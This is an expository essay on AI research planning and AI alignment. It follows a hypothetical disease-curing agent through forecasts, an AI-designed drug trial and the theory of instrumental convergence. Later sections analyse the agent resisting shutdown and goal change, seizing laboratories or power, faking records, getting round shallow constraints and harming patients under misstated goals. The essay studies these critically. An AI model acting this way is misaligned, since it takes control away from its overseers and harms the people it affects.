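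The agent would also need to know in advance how much each extra hour of thinking would improve its plan, and often it can only find that out for certain by doing the thinking.

Even the choice of what to think about has no simple rule. Hay and colleagues show that no index like Weitzman's, which scores each option separately, always works when the agent can adopt an option without examining it first. We can adapt their example to D:

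- A gene therapy would cure either 5,000 or 35,000 patients, with equal probability.
- A drug would cure either 22,500 or 37,500, with equal probability.
- The agent can simulate either treatment to learn the true number, at a cost of 2,000 cures.

If these are the only treatments, the agent should simulate the gene therapy first, because it might turn out better than the drug's average of 30,000. Adding an old treatment that is certain to cure 30,000 reverses the order, even though the agent already knows everything about it. The agent should now simulate the drug first, because it can fall back on the old treatment if the drug turns out worse.

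In practice, agents use approximations. Lin and colleagues' agent assumes that it will think for only one more step, then checks again after that step. The agent can stop thinking too early, but it did well in their experiments when there was a lot to gain from choosing the right amount of planning.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose looking for the program that would do best over all the decisions it will face, given the computer it runs on, rather than the ideal amount of thinking for each decision. Similarly, a research institute could adopt a standing rule, such as spending a day planning any experiment that takes a month and a month planning any that takes three years. It could work out the rule once and use it for hundreds of experiments.

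### How much time does faster thinking save?

An agent that thought a hundred times faster could do a month's analysis in about seven hours. The delay would lose 4 cures instead of 400, so many more analyses would be worth doing. But cells would still grow, and the disease would still progress, at the same rate as before.

Suppose that curing D takes ten years, four spent on design and analysis and six on laboratory work and trials. If thinking becomes s times faster and the experiments take E years, the total is 4/s + E years. The table shows this total for different speeds, with the speed-up over the original ten years in brackets.

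| Speed of thinking | Experiments take 6 years | Experiments take 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 7 years (1.4) |
| 10 times faster | 6.4 years (1.6) | 3.4 years (2.9) |
| 100 times faster | 6.04 years (1.7) | 3.04 years (3.3) |
| Instant | 6 years (1.7) | 3 years (3.3) |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Once thinking takes only a few weeks, experiments take up almost all the time, so making the agent even faster hardly helps. Going from a hundred times faster to a thousand times faster would save 13 days.

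Suppose every patient takes the slowing drug and 5,000 die each year. About 50,000 would be alive when the ten-year programme ended. Thinking a hundred times faster would raise this to 69,800, and also halving the experimental time would raise it to 84,800. Faster thinking might help reduce the experimental time, since an agent that has time to consider each experiment more carefully may need fewer of them.

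### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much bolder estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It would direct laboratory work as well as analyse the results.

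Amodei asks how much each extra bit of intelligence would help, which he calls the *marginal returns to intelligence*. Research can run short of things other than intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as trial regulations, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to loosen with time, because a clever enough agent could, for example, invent an experiment in cells to replace a slow one in animals.

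He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that better thinking could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general.

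These examples show that some discoveries were delayed for lack of an idea. However, they are drawn from past successes, which leaves out good ideas that failed because nobody had the data or instruments to pursue them.

The forecast is also about a whole field, which can speed up without any one project finishing sooner. If AI ran ten times as many programmes at once, biologists might make ten times as many discoveries a year, even though each still took ten years. This would make a cure for D more likely, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for patients. The D programme could go ten times faster only if its six years of experiments shrank to less than one.

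Amodei doubts that biology could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious, arguing that he gives no reason why AI would stop improving once it is a little smarter than the smartest people. Amodei does expect AI to build better AI, but thinks diminishing returns to intelligence would limit the effect.

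The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he used the same definition and wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. It is therefore too early to check the forecast.

### Javorsky's objections

The physician Emilia Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence. She is enthusiastic about AI tools built for particular medical tasks. But in her essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026) and an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds up a cure for cancer.

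Javorsky points out that medical knowledge is growing very quickly and that there are more scientists than laboratories can support, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that more research doesn't automatically produce more cures. It is weaker evidence about whether more intelligence would help, because more papers don't necessarily contain better ideas. The number of treatments could also have stayed flat because laboratory tests are poor at predicting what will work in patients.

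Her point about data is harder to answer. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database of protein sequences and structures that scientists had built over decades. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. In the United States, they don't even have a shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that clinics already produce. An agent could reason perfectly from the existing records and still not know what happened in patients nobody measured.

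Javorsky also argues that physics has known laws from which an AI can reason, while biology has none, and that simulating even a minute of a human body is infeasible. A complete simulation therefore can't replace trials, but an agent can choose better experiments without one, as the hepatitis C replicons showed.

She and Amodei agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He counts data, complexity and slow experiments among the limits on what AI can do, and she wants AI to help find early signs of disease and predict which compounds are toxic. They disagree about how far a very capable AI could get around those limits by inventing new measurements and running the experiments itself. No existing result settles this, but the drugs AI has already helped design show how the time in drug development is currently spent.

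### What happened to an AI-designed drug?

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills patients three to four years after diagnosis on average. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to block, TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took about 18 months to get from the protein to a compound ready for the final safety tests before human trials. The paper also describes a first safety trial, which compared the drug with a placebo in 78 healthy people.

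In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then tested it for 12 weeks in 71 patients, who received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

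The result is encouraging but uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval for each group, 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from roughly −11 to 248 ml. Because that interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the difference. Only 12 of the 18 patients on that dose (67%) completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group, according to Drug Discovery and Development. The patients also all lived in China.

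In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a phase III trial, the kind of large trial that regulators usually require for approval. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial, if all goes well.

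Designing the compound instantly would have saved Insilico only 18 months, less than half the time this last stage will probably take. On average, someone diagnosed when the trial began would live about as long as the approval takes. The trial's main measure is how quickly patients lose lung capacity, so rentosertib could succeed by slowing the disease without curing anyone.

Faster design also hasn't clearly led to drugs that work more often. Drug Discovery and Development cites earlier analyses in which about 40% of AI-designed drugs passed phase II, where researchers look for signs of benefit in patients, about the same share as for other drugs. Companies dropped one AI-designed cancer drug, and another AI-designed drug failed against dermatitis. Few AI-designed drugs had reached phase II at the time of the analyses, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

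### Which delays could better thinking remove?

We can divide the D programme's six years of laboratory work and trials into three equal parts. The figures are invented, but they show one way better planning could halve the total.

| What takes the time | Now | With better planning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating work after a candidate fails | 2 years | 6 months |
| Recruiting patients and waiting for regulators | 2 years | 6 months |
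| Waiting to see whether treated patients recover | 2 years | 2 years |

An agent that chose better candidates would have to start again less often. If 40% of drugs pass phase II, it needs to test 2.5 on average to find one that passes, and if 80% pass, it needs 1.25. But it can choose better only if a laboratory measurement predicts what happens in people. Scannell and Singh note that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Nobody had predicted from those compounds' effects in animals that they would treat depression.

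A more effective drug would also need a smaller trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. Suppose 80% of untreated patients survive for a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 85%, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 95%, about 70 in each group are enough. As Javorsky points out, the number of patients can't be increased, so the agent could finish recruiting for the smaller trial much sooner.

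Both trials would still have to follow each patient for a year. A trial's length depends on how soon the disease shows an effect. Amodei notes that COVID vaccines took nine months to approve and thinks two might have been enough. Javorsky replies that COVID was an unusually easy case. People who caught it had symptoms within 7 to 10 days, while most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Scientists had also worked on the vaccine technology for more than a decade before the pandemic.

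Even if thinking were instant and the other delays disappeared, the D programme would still take two years, so it could be at most five times faster. To do better, the agent would need an earlier sign that the drug was working. It might find that the level of the harmful protein in patients' blood falls within a month of successful treatment. But the drug might lower the protein without keeping anyone alive, so the agent has to follow some treated patients long enough to compare their survival with that of untreated patients. Once it has done this for one drug, it can probably test similar drugs much faster.

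The agent also can't find out early whether a cure lasts. If D can return after five years, finding out how often it does takes five years of follow-up. But the agent can offer the drug to everyone as soon as it looks better than the alternatives, and keep monitoring the people who took it first.

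## Which subgoals follow whatever the disease?

Suppose two more agents each have a different disease to cure. A parasite causes disease E, and a single faulty gene causes disease F. Working backward from each cure leads to different experiments, but the three chains pass through many of the same points:

| What the agent needs | Disease D (harmful protein) | Disease E (parasite) | Disease F (faulty gene) |
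|---|---|---|---|
| Money | To run a large drug trial | To run trials in remote villages | To build a gene therapy factory |
| Laboratories | To grow patients' cells | To grow the parasite | To make a virus that carries the working gene |
| Computing power | To predict which compounds block the protein | To compare strains of the parasite | To find where in the genome a new gene would do no harm |
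| Knowledge | Which protein kills patients | How the parasite survives existing drugs | Which cells need the working gene |

Each agent also has to keep operating, and keep the same goal, until its cure is ready. If someone changed the D agent's goal to curing E, it would switch its laboratories to working on E, and fewer people with D would survive. So while its goal is still to cure D, it has a reason to prevent the change.

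Other subgoals depend on the disease. If flies spread the parasite, the E agent may need to breed flies, which would be useless against D or F. Someone who knew only that a machine was trying to cure some disease could predict that it would look for money and laboratories, but not that it would breed flies.

### What did Omohundro and Bostrom claim?

Many goals outside medicine require the same things. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with almost any goal would try to improve themselves, act rationally, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. They would also guard against faking their own success, such as by editing their record of how many patients they had cured. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's description of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless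 explicitly counteracted". Without special precautions, Omohundro wrote, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of what he called *instrumental convergence*. Some subgoals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goal unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as power.

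Bostrom's statement moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal realization:** Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
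- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of agents will probably seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** A wide range of agents will probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The chains for D, E and F support only goal realization. To establish goal pursuit, we also need to know what drawbacks gaining power has for the agent and what else the agent cares about. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

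Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need an account of what counts as helping to achieve a goal. For the D agent, we can say that something helps if it raises the expected number of cures compared with what the agent would otherwise do.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to establish mathematically what agents tend to do when we don't know their goals. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off and cure nothing, or keep running and cure only one of three diseases, D, E or F. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the machine values most, there is a three-in-four chance that it keeps running, because three of the outcomes require it to.

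The argument also works if we start with a single goal. Suppose a machine values being off at 4 and the three cures at 3, 2 and 1. We can assign these four values to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest value in six of them, and a cure gets it in the other 18. The same is true of any goal with a single favourite outcome. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" goals, they mean it holds for most such rearrangements of any given goal.

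Their general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one choice leads to a larger set of final outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then the first choice is better for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately reaches only one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals, most of which have nothing to do with the game's score.

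Turner and colleagues define *power* as how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, the best of two is worth 2/3, and the best of three is worth 3/4. In the small case, the machine has a power of 1/2 if it switches itself off and 3/4 if it keeps running. (It is a coincidence that 3/4 is also the share of goals that favour running.)

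The more powerful choice isn't always best for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample, and we can reproduce its numbers with our three diseases. Suppose a machine can open a small laboratory that can cure either D or E, or spend slightly longer building an institute that can cure any of the three. The institute gives it a power of 3/4 and the laboratory 2/3. But a machine that most wants to cure D or E will choose the laboratory, because it can reach that cure sooner, and only one that most wants to cure F will build the institute. If each cure is equally likely to be the one it most wants, the machine chooses the less powerful option two times out of three.

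This can't happen at a fork where the two choices lead to sets of final outcomes with none in common and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common when actions are irreversible. They proved their theorems only for perfect decision-makers in simplified worlds with a finite number of states, but they expect the main conclusions to apply more widely.

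### Does the average matter if the goal is fixed?

The D agent already has a particular goal, which may not favour what most goals favour. Thorstad illustrates this objection with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would favour robbery if the values were swapped, but he acts on the values he has, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the others. Similarly, if a machine learns good values from reasonable training, that may not be a matter of luck.

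The share of goals that favour an option also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that a machine can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states, they would make up ten of the 13 outcomes in our small case, and 77% of goals would favour entering it. If most machines really would enter Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they wouldn't, because a sensible machine would treat the ten states as much the same, then we can't predict what a machine will do just by counting outcomes.

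For the D agent, we can answer both objections by leaving out the average. The agent can cure people only while it is running, so it has a reason to keep running. Dividing the switched-off state into ten makes no difference, since the agent cures nobody in any of them. Clark argues more generally that if a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent too early makes success less likely, whatever other agents might want.

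The size of this effect depends on why someone might stop the agent. Suppose its plan would cure 55,000 people in year nine, and each year there is a 1% chance that its owners will shut it down for reasons unrelated to the project. The chance of a shutdown before the cure is ready is about 8.6%, so if nobody continues the work, about 4,800 fewer people are cured on average. If another team could finish equally well, shutting the agent down would not reduce the number of cures. If the owners would stop it only when its plan was failing, being easy to stop might even save lives. Clark's argument therefore applies only to an agent that is sure of its goal and its own competence, and so sees no benefit in correction. Clark also acknowledges that we can't tell how strongly an agent will act on an incentive just from knowing that it has one.

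The average still matters when we don't know what goal a machine has. Its designers might intend it to cure D, but it could learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Clark describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals compatible with its training. The argument is mathematical rather than experimental, but it considers a much smaller set of goals than every possible rearrangement.

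Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must protect its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require this. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent is never failing to pursue a goal it has at the time.

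This may be right about what counts as irrational. But the D agent chooses whatever it predicts will lead to the most cures, and it makes that prediction before any change. It will keep its goal if it predicts that a new one would mean fewer cures, and accept the new one if it predicts more. Suppose the agent has five laboratories, and a donor offers it thirty if it agrees to be permanently changed to care about D and E equally. If it would then use fifteen of them for D, accepting would serve its original goal better than refusing.

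### How many laboratories does the agent want?

Laboratories are useful to the D agent, but acquiring them takes time. Suppose r laboratories would finish the research in 12/r years, and the agent needs a years to acquire each one. If it acquires them all before starting, the total time is:

12/r + a × r

The table shows the total time in years when each laboratory takes half a year to acquire and when each takes 0.05 years (about 18 days).

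| Laboratories | 0.5 years each | 0.05 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.05 |
| 5 | **4.9** | 2.65 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 8.3 | **1.55** |
| 16 | 8.75 | **1.55** |
| 30 | 15.4 | 1.9 |

If each laboratory takes half a year to acquire, the agent should stop at five. The fifth shortens the research from 3 years to 2.4, saving 0.6 years, which is more than the half year spent acquiring it. A sixth would shorten the research only to 2 years, saving 0.4 years but taking 0.5 to acquire. An agent that acquired thirty would take longer overall than if it had stopped at one.

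If each laboratory takes 0.05 years to acquire, the best number is 15 or 16. The best number is always close to √(12/a), so an agent that can acquire laboratories ten times faster wants about three times as many. It also spends less time acquiring them, about 0.8 years instead of 2.5, so an observer who judged by that time would wrongly conclude that it wants fewer.

In this model, the agent stops acquiring laboratories only because acquiring them takes time. If the world had only twenty suitable laboratories and each took less than about eleven days to acquire, the agent would take all of them, because even the twentieth would save more time than it took to acquire. The agent might also use its first laboratories to earn money for the next, so that each took less time to acquire than the last.

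Some goals need hardly any resources. Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. At the other extreme, *Instrumental Convergence*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a superintelligence with desires that nothing could fully satisfy. Such a machine would always have a use for more resources and would prefer not to share the universe with a rival.

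The D agent's goal is limited, since it can't cure more than 100,000 people. This lowers the value of extra resources but doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose the agent has a treatment that works for 99.9% of patients, leaving 100 uncured. Another laboratory that halved the failures would let it cure 50 more people, so the agent would want the laboratory if acquiring it prevented fewer than 50 cures elsewhere. An agent with a limited goal may therefore keep seeking more resources when they are very easy to acquire.

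### What can we predict about an unknown goal?

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we had no idea what she wanted. He assumes that chance determines her desires. In a one-off choice between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or makes several choices in a row, he finds three tendencies:

- **Leaving less to chance:** An option that could lead to many outcomes probably mixes some that Sia likes with some that she doesn't, so it is less likely to be her favourite. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
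- **Having more choices later:** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and is equally likely to prefer any of the ten. She takes today's prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits 90% of the time.
- **Keeping her desires:** If her desires changed, she might later choose something that she doesn't want now.

Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, better thinking or better technology. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent with random desires can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. She is more likely to play. Gallow adds that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

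One answer is that Gallow lets Sia care about what she does as well as what results from it, so she might dislike running laboratories even if they gave her everything else she wanted. That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but the D agent cares only about patients. Another answer is that Gallow's general results don't assume that resources make an agent better at achieving many different goals. If we add that assumption, a tendency to seek resources reappears.

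Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents what an agent can do as the set of gambles over outcomes it can bring about. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every gamble the other does, and some others. An agent with a random goal is then more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If that situation expands the set of gambles in every direction, almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Twenty free laboratories would give the D agent at least as much power in this sense as five, because it could leave fifteen unused.

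Real laboratories aren't free, and Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a machine can have one of two tools. With a shield, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With a lever, it can give any one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

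A machine that rates three outcomes as perfect and one as worthless will choose the shield, which guarantees a perfect outcome, because the lever leaves a 1 in 6 chance of the worthless one. If the machine rates only one outcome as perfect, it will choose the lever, which gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/3 for the shield. So we need to know something about a machine's goal to predict which tool it will choose. Engineers who know the goal can make that prediction without a general ranking, as we did for the D agent's laboratories.

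### Would the agent seek power over everyone?

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents that could get *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would like this power, because it would let them get whatever they most want. Whether they would try to gain it depends on the risks and how well they expect to do without it.

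Suppose the D agent expects to cure 55,000 people by working within the law, and 90,000 if it controlled every laboratory, factory and government. If it tried to seize control and failed, its owners would shut it down and it would cure nobody. It would try only if the chance of success was above 61%. If its lawful plan would cure 85,000 people, the chance would have to be above 94%. In a world where many powerful people and machines keep each other in check, the chance might be far lower, and Tarsney thinks convergence might then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

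Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that many agents would avoid being shut down, but an agent could do that without wanting to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. By their definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

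An agent can sometimes gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. But he thinks power must be at least partly *rivalrous* when agents want different things and won't give way, so that one has more only if another has less. If only one project can use a laboratory at a time and the D agent takes all twenty laboratories, none are left for people with E and F.

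That is the best answer to Thorstad, at least for an agent like this one. His bank robbery example depends on the robber having other values that outweigh the money. The D agent is defined as having no other values, so it would take laboratories from the E patients if that led to more cures for D. The result might still fall far short of catastrophe, because the agent might need only five laboratories or have little chance of taking more by force. But it would hold back only because taking more wasn't worth the effort or was unlikely to succeed, and both could change as it became more capable. Real machines may not have such a narrow goal, so Thorstad's objection still applies to claims about AI in general.

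### Limits that come with a subgoal

An agent running a large project would probably delegate acquiring laboratories to a *subagent*, such as a department or another program. In the 2025 essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a job comes with limits. Their example is someone who needs cocoa to bake a chocolate cake. A person who cared only about the cake wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done, but would mind if it melted during the search for cocoa, because then there would be no cake.

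Similarly, suppose the D agent has four laboratories, and the subagent can get a fifth by taking over the factory that makes the drug that slows the disease. The new laboratory would shorten the research by about seven months, but without the drug most patients would die before the cure was ready. A subagent that understood why the agent wanted laboratories would leave the factory alone. It would also stop acquiring laboratories once the project had enough, even if it could easily get more.

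Other subagents would be recruiting patients and running trials with the same money and staff. To avoid getting in their way, the subagent would have to leave enough for them, tell them what it was using, and change course when the plan changed. An agent that treated laboratories as its final goal would have reason to do this only where it helped to get more laboratories. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that a machine whose goals are all instrumental might be safer, though this is a research proposal and the design has not been tested.

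The limits apply only if the subagent knows what the rest of the project needs. If the D agent rewarded it only for the number of laboratories it acquired, it might well take the drug factory. Even a subagent that understood the project perfectly would protect only what helped to cure D. It would spare the drug factory because patients with D needed the drug, but would have no such reason to spare a laboratory where researchers were about to find a cure for E.

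## What goes wrong if the goal is stated only as "cure the disease"?

So far the D agent's goal has been for as many as possible of 100,000 particular people to be alive and free of D in ten years. Someone instructing a machine would be more likely to just say "cure the disease". A person hearing this would fill in the rest, but an agent that scores plans needs an exact scoring rule, and "cure the disease" could become several different rules.

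### Four ways to state the goal

Suppose the rule is that no living person should have D. Curing everyone would satisfy it, but so would the death of everyone who has D, which is much easier to bring about. Because D is fatal, the agent would only have to wait. It would take the slowing drug away from patients, since the drug keeps them alive, and if the goal had a deadline, it might kill the patients itself.

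Now suppose the rule is to find a cure as soon as possible. Tests in cells and mice take years, and researchers run them mainly to avoid wasting trials on useless or dangerous compounds. If one compound in 10,000 works, as in the earlier example, the agent could skip these tests and give each of the 100,000 patients a different compound. About ten would get one that works. The agent would have its cure as soon as the first patient recovered, even if the compounds had poisoned many others. The rule also doesn't require it to give the cure to anyone else.

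If the goal is the highest recorded cure rate, the agent could cure one patient with a mild case and stop, for a rate of 100%. It could also diagnose D in 900,000 healthy people, give them sugar pills and record them as cured, which would produce a rate of 90% without helping anybody. Editing the database would be even easier. Omohundro expected agents to guard against faking their own success, but this agent's goal is only a good record, so changing the record would count as real success. Real AI systems have often found ways to raise a score without doing the task it was meant to measure.

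"Patients alive and free of D" is a much better rule, because dead patients and false records don't count. But if the rule counts anyone who ever has D, an agent with a cheap cure could raise its score by giving healthy people the disease and then curing them. The D agent's goal avoids this by counting only the 100,000 people who have D at the start.

Even that goal leaves out a great deal. Suppose keeping every patient sedated for the nine years until the cure is ready would prevent 500 deaths from other causes. The agent would sedate them all, because time awake has no effect on its score. A treatment that killed people in year eleven would score as well as one that kept working. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the things it can change, it often pushes the others to extreme values, and we may care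 about one of them.

A longer description of the goal helps only partly. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, suggest that success against cancer could mean having a treatment that removes all the cancer cells in a patient's body, leaves the other cells intact and does the patient no other harm. An agent with this goal wouldn't poison the patients it cured, but it might still poison other people while looking for the treatment.

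Any goal that concerns only the outcome has this gap. Barnett and Gillen define such a goal by the condition

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

where a is what the agent did, s is how things turned out, g is whether it achieved the goal, and ε is a very small number. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing tells us about another. Once we know how things turned out, in other words, finding out what the agent did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. If two programmes each leave the same 55,000 people cured, they get the same score, even if one tested its drugs on volunteers and the other on prisoners.

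### Russell's cancer example

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a well-known example of a goal that leaves too much out. People ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In the NZ Herald's retelling, the machine quickly digests all the literature and forms hypotheses. In the book, it then gives people tumours so that it can test its compounds on them, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

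The machine's medical reasoning is sound. Javorsky pointed out that researchers can't increase the number of patients available for a trial, but Russell's machine can, by making healthy people sick. Its goal doesn't include keeping them healthy, so their health is one of the variables it can push to an extreme.

This thought experiment assumes a machine powerful enough to act before anyone can stop it. A weaker machine with the same goal would be limited to smaller harms that it could get away with, such as telling volunteers less than it knew about the risks, but it would cause them for the same reason.

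### Wouldn't a capable machine know what was meant?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks such stories are self-contradictory. He argues that a program smart enough to find ways to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing those people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them. He compares it to a self-driving car, which can become a better driver without starting to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

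If the D agent learns that forced experiments would horrify people, it adds this to its world model, which helps it predict who would object and what they would do. But its critic still evaluates the predicted outcome by counting cures. Similarly, a con artist often understands very well what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them. Better understanding could therefore make the agent more dangerous, because it could more easily avoid the people who would stop it.

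Russell's reply is convincing for a machine whose fixed goal leaves something out, but it doesn't show that people have to build machines that way. Developers can train a machine to treat an instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants, and today's chatbots mostly do this. If someone asks one how to cure a disease, it doesn't suggest killing the patients. If a machine's goal is to do what people meant, working out what they meant affects what it tries to achieve.

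The difficulty is then giving the machine that goal and not a similar one. Barnett and Gillen argue that training a machine on its behaviour specifies its goals very imprecisely, because many different goals lead to the same behaviour. A machine that wants to do what people meant and one that wants people to approve of its answers would behave alike as long as doing what people meant was the best way to win approval. They might start to differ only when the second machine found that it could hide a failed trial. This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and how far apart the goals would end up in practice is an open question.

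### Can constraints close the gaps?

The most obvious remedy is to forbid the bad plans. The agent would still look for the plan that cures the most people, but only among plans that break no rules.

Russell doubts that people could list enough rules. In an interview with Pomeroy in *The promises and perils of AI*, he imagines asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a very efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If we tell it to preserve the oxygen, its next plan poisons the fish, and after we add a rule about the fish, we have to think of the seaweed. Each new rule removes one plan, and the agent moves on to the best remaining one, which may be bad in a way nobody has thought of.

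Barnett and Gillen distinguish between *shallow* and *deep* constraints. A shallow constraint is easy to state but fails when an agent searches for ways around it. For example, an agent that may not make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. Similarly, a determined murderer could get around a rule against killing people in recognisable ways. A deep constraint covers the rule's purpose. A deep version of the rule against false statements might require that talking to the agent never makes anyone's beliefs less accurate, or that nobody would be upset by how the agent communicated if they knew everything the agent knew.

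The rule "Give no patient an experimental drug without consent" is fairly shallow if consent means a signature. The D agent could offer the slowing drug only to people who sign the consent form, and nearly all of them would sign because they would die sooner without it. It could also get around the rule by calling the new compound a food supplement, or by testing it on healthy people, who aren't patients. A deeper version would forbid giving anyone a substance that they would refuse if they understood the risks and could say no without losing anything.

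That version is much harder to get around but also much harder to apply. Anyone can check for a signature, but applying this version requires predicting whether a patient would have refused under other conditions, and the agent itself makes that prediction. If its estimates are uncertain, it will tend to find plans for which they happen to be too favourable, because those plans cure more people.

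Deep constraints also look a lot like goals. Barnett and Gillen note that they are usually most natural to express as outcomes, and the law similarly defines murder by result, intent and causal influence. A deep constraint remains a constraint only if the agent never weighs it against cures. Barnett and Gillen claim only that good constraints have to withstand an agent that is creatively looking for loopholes, not that such constraints are impossible.

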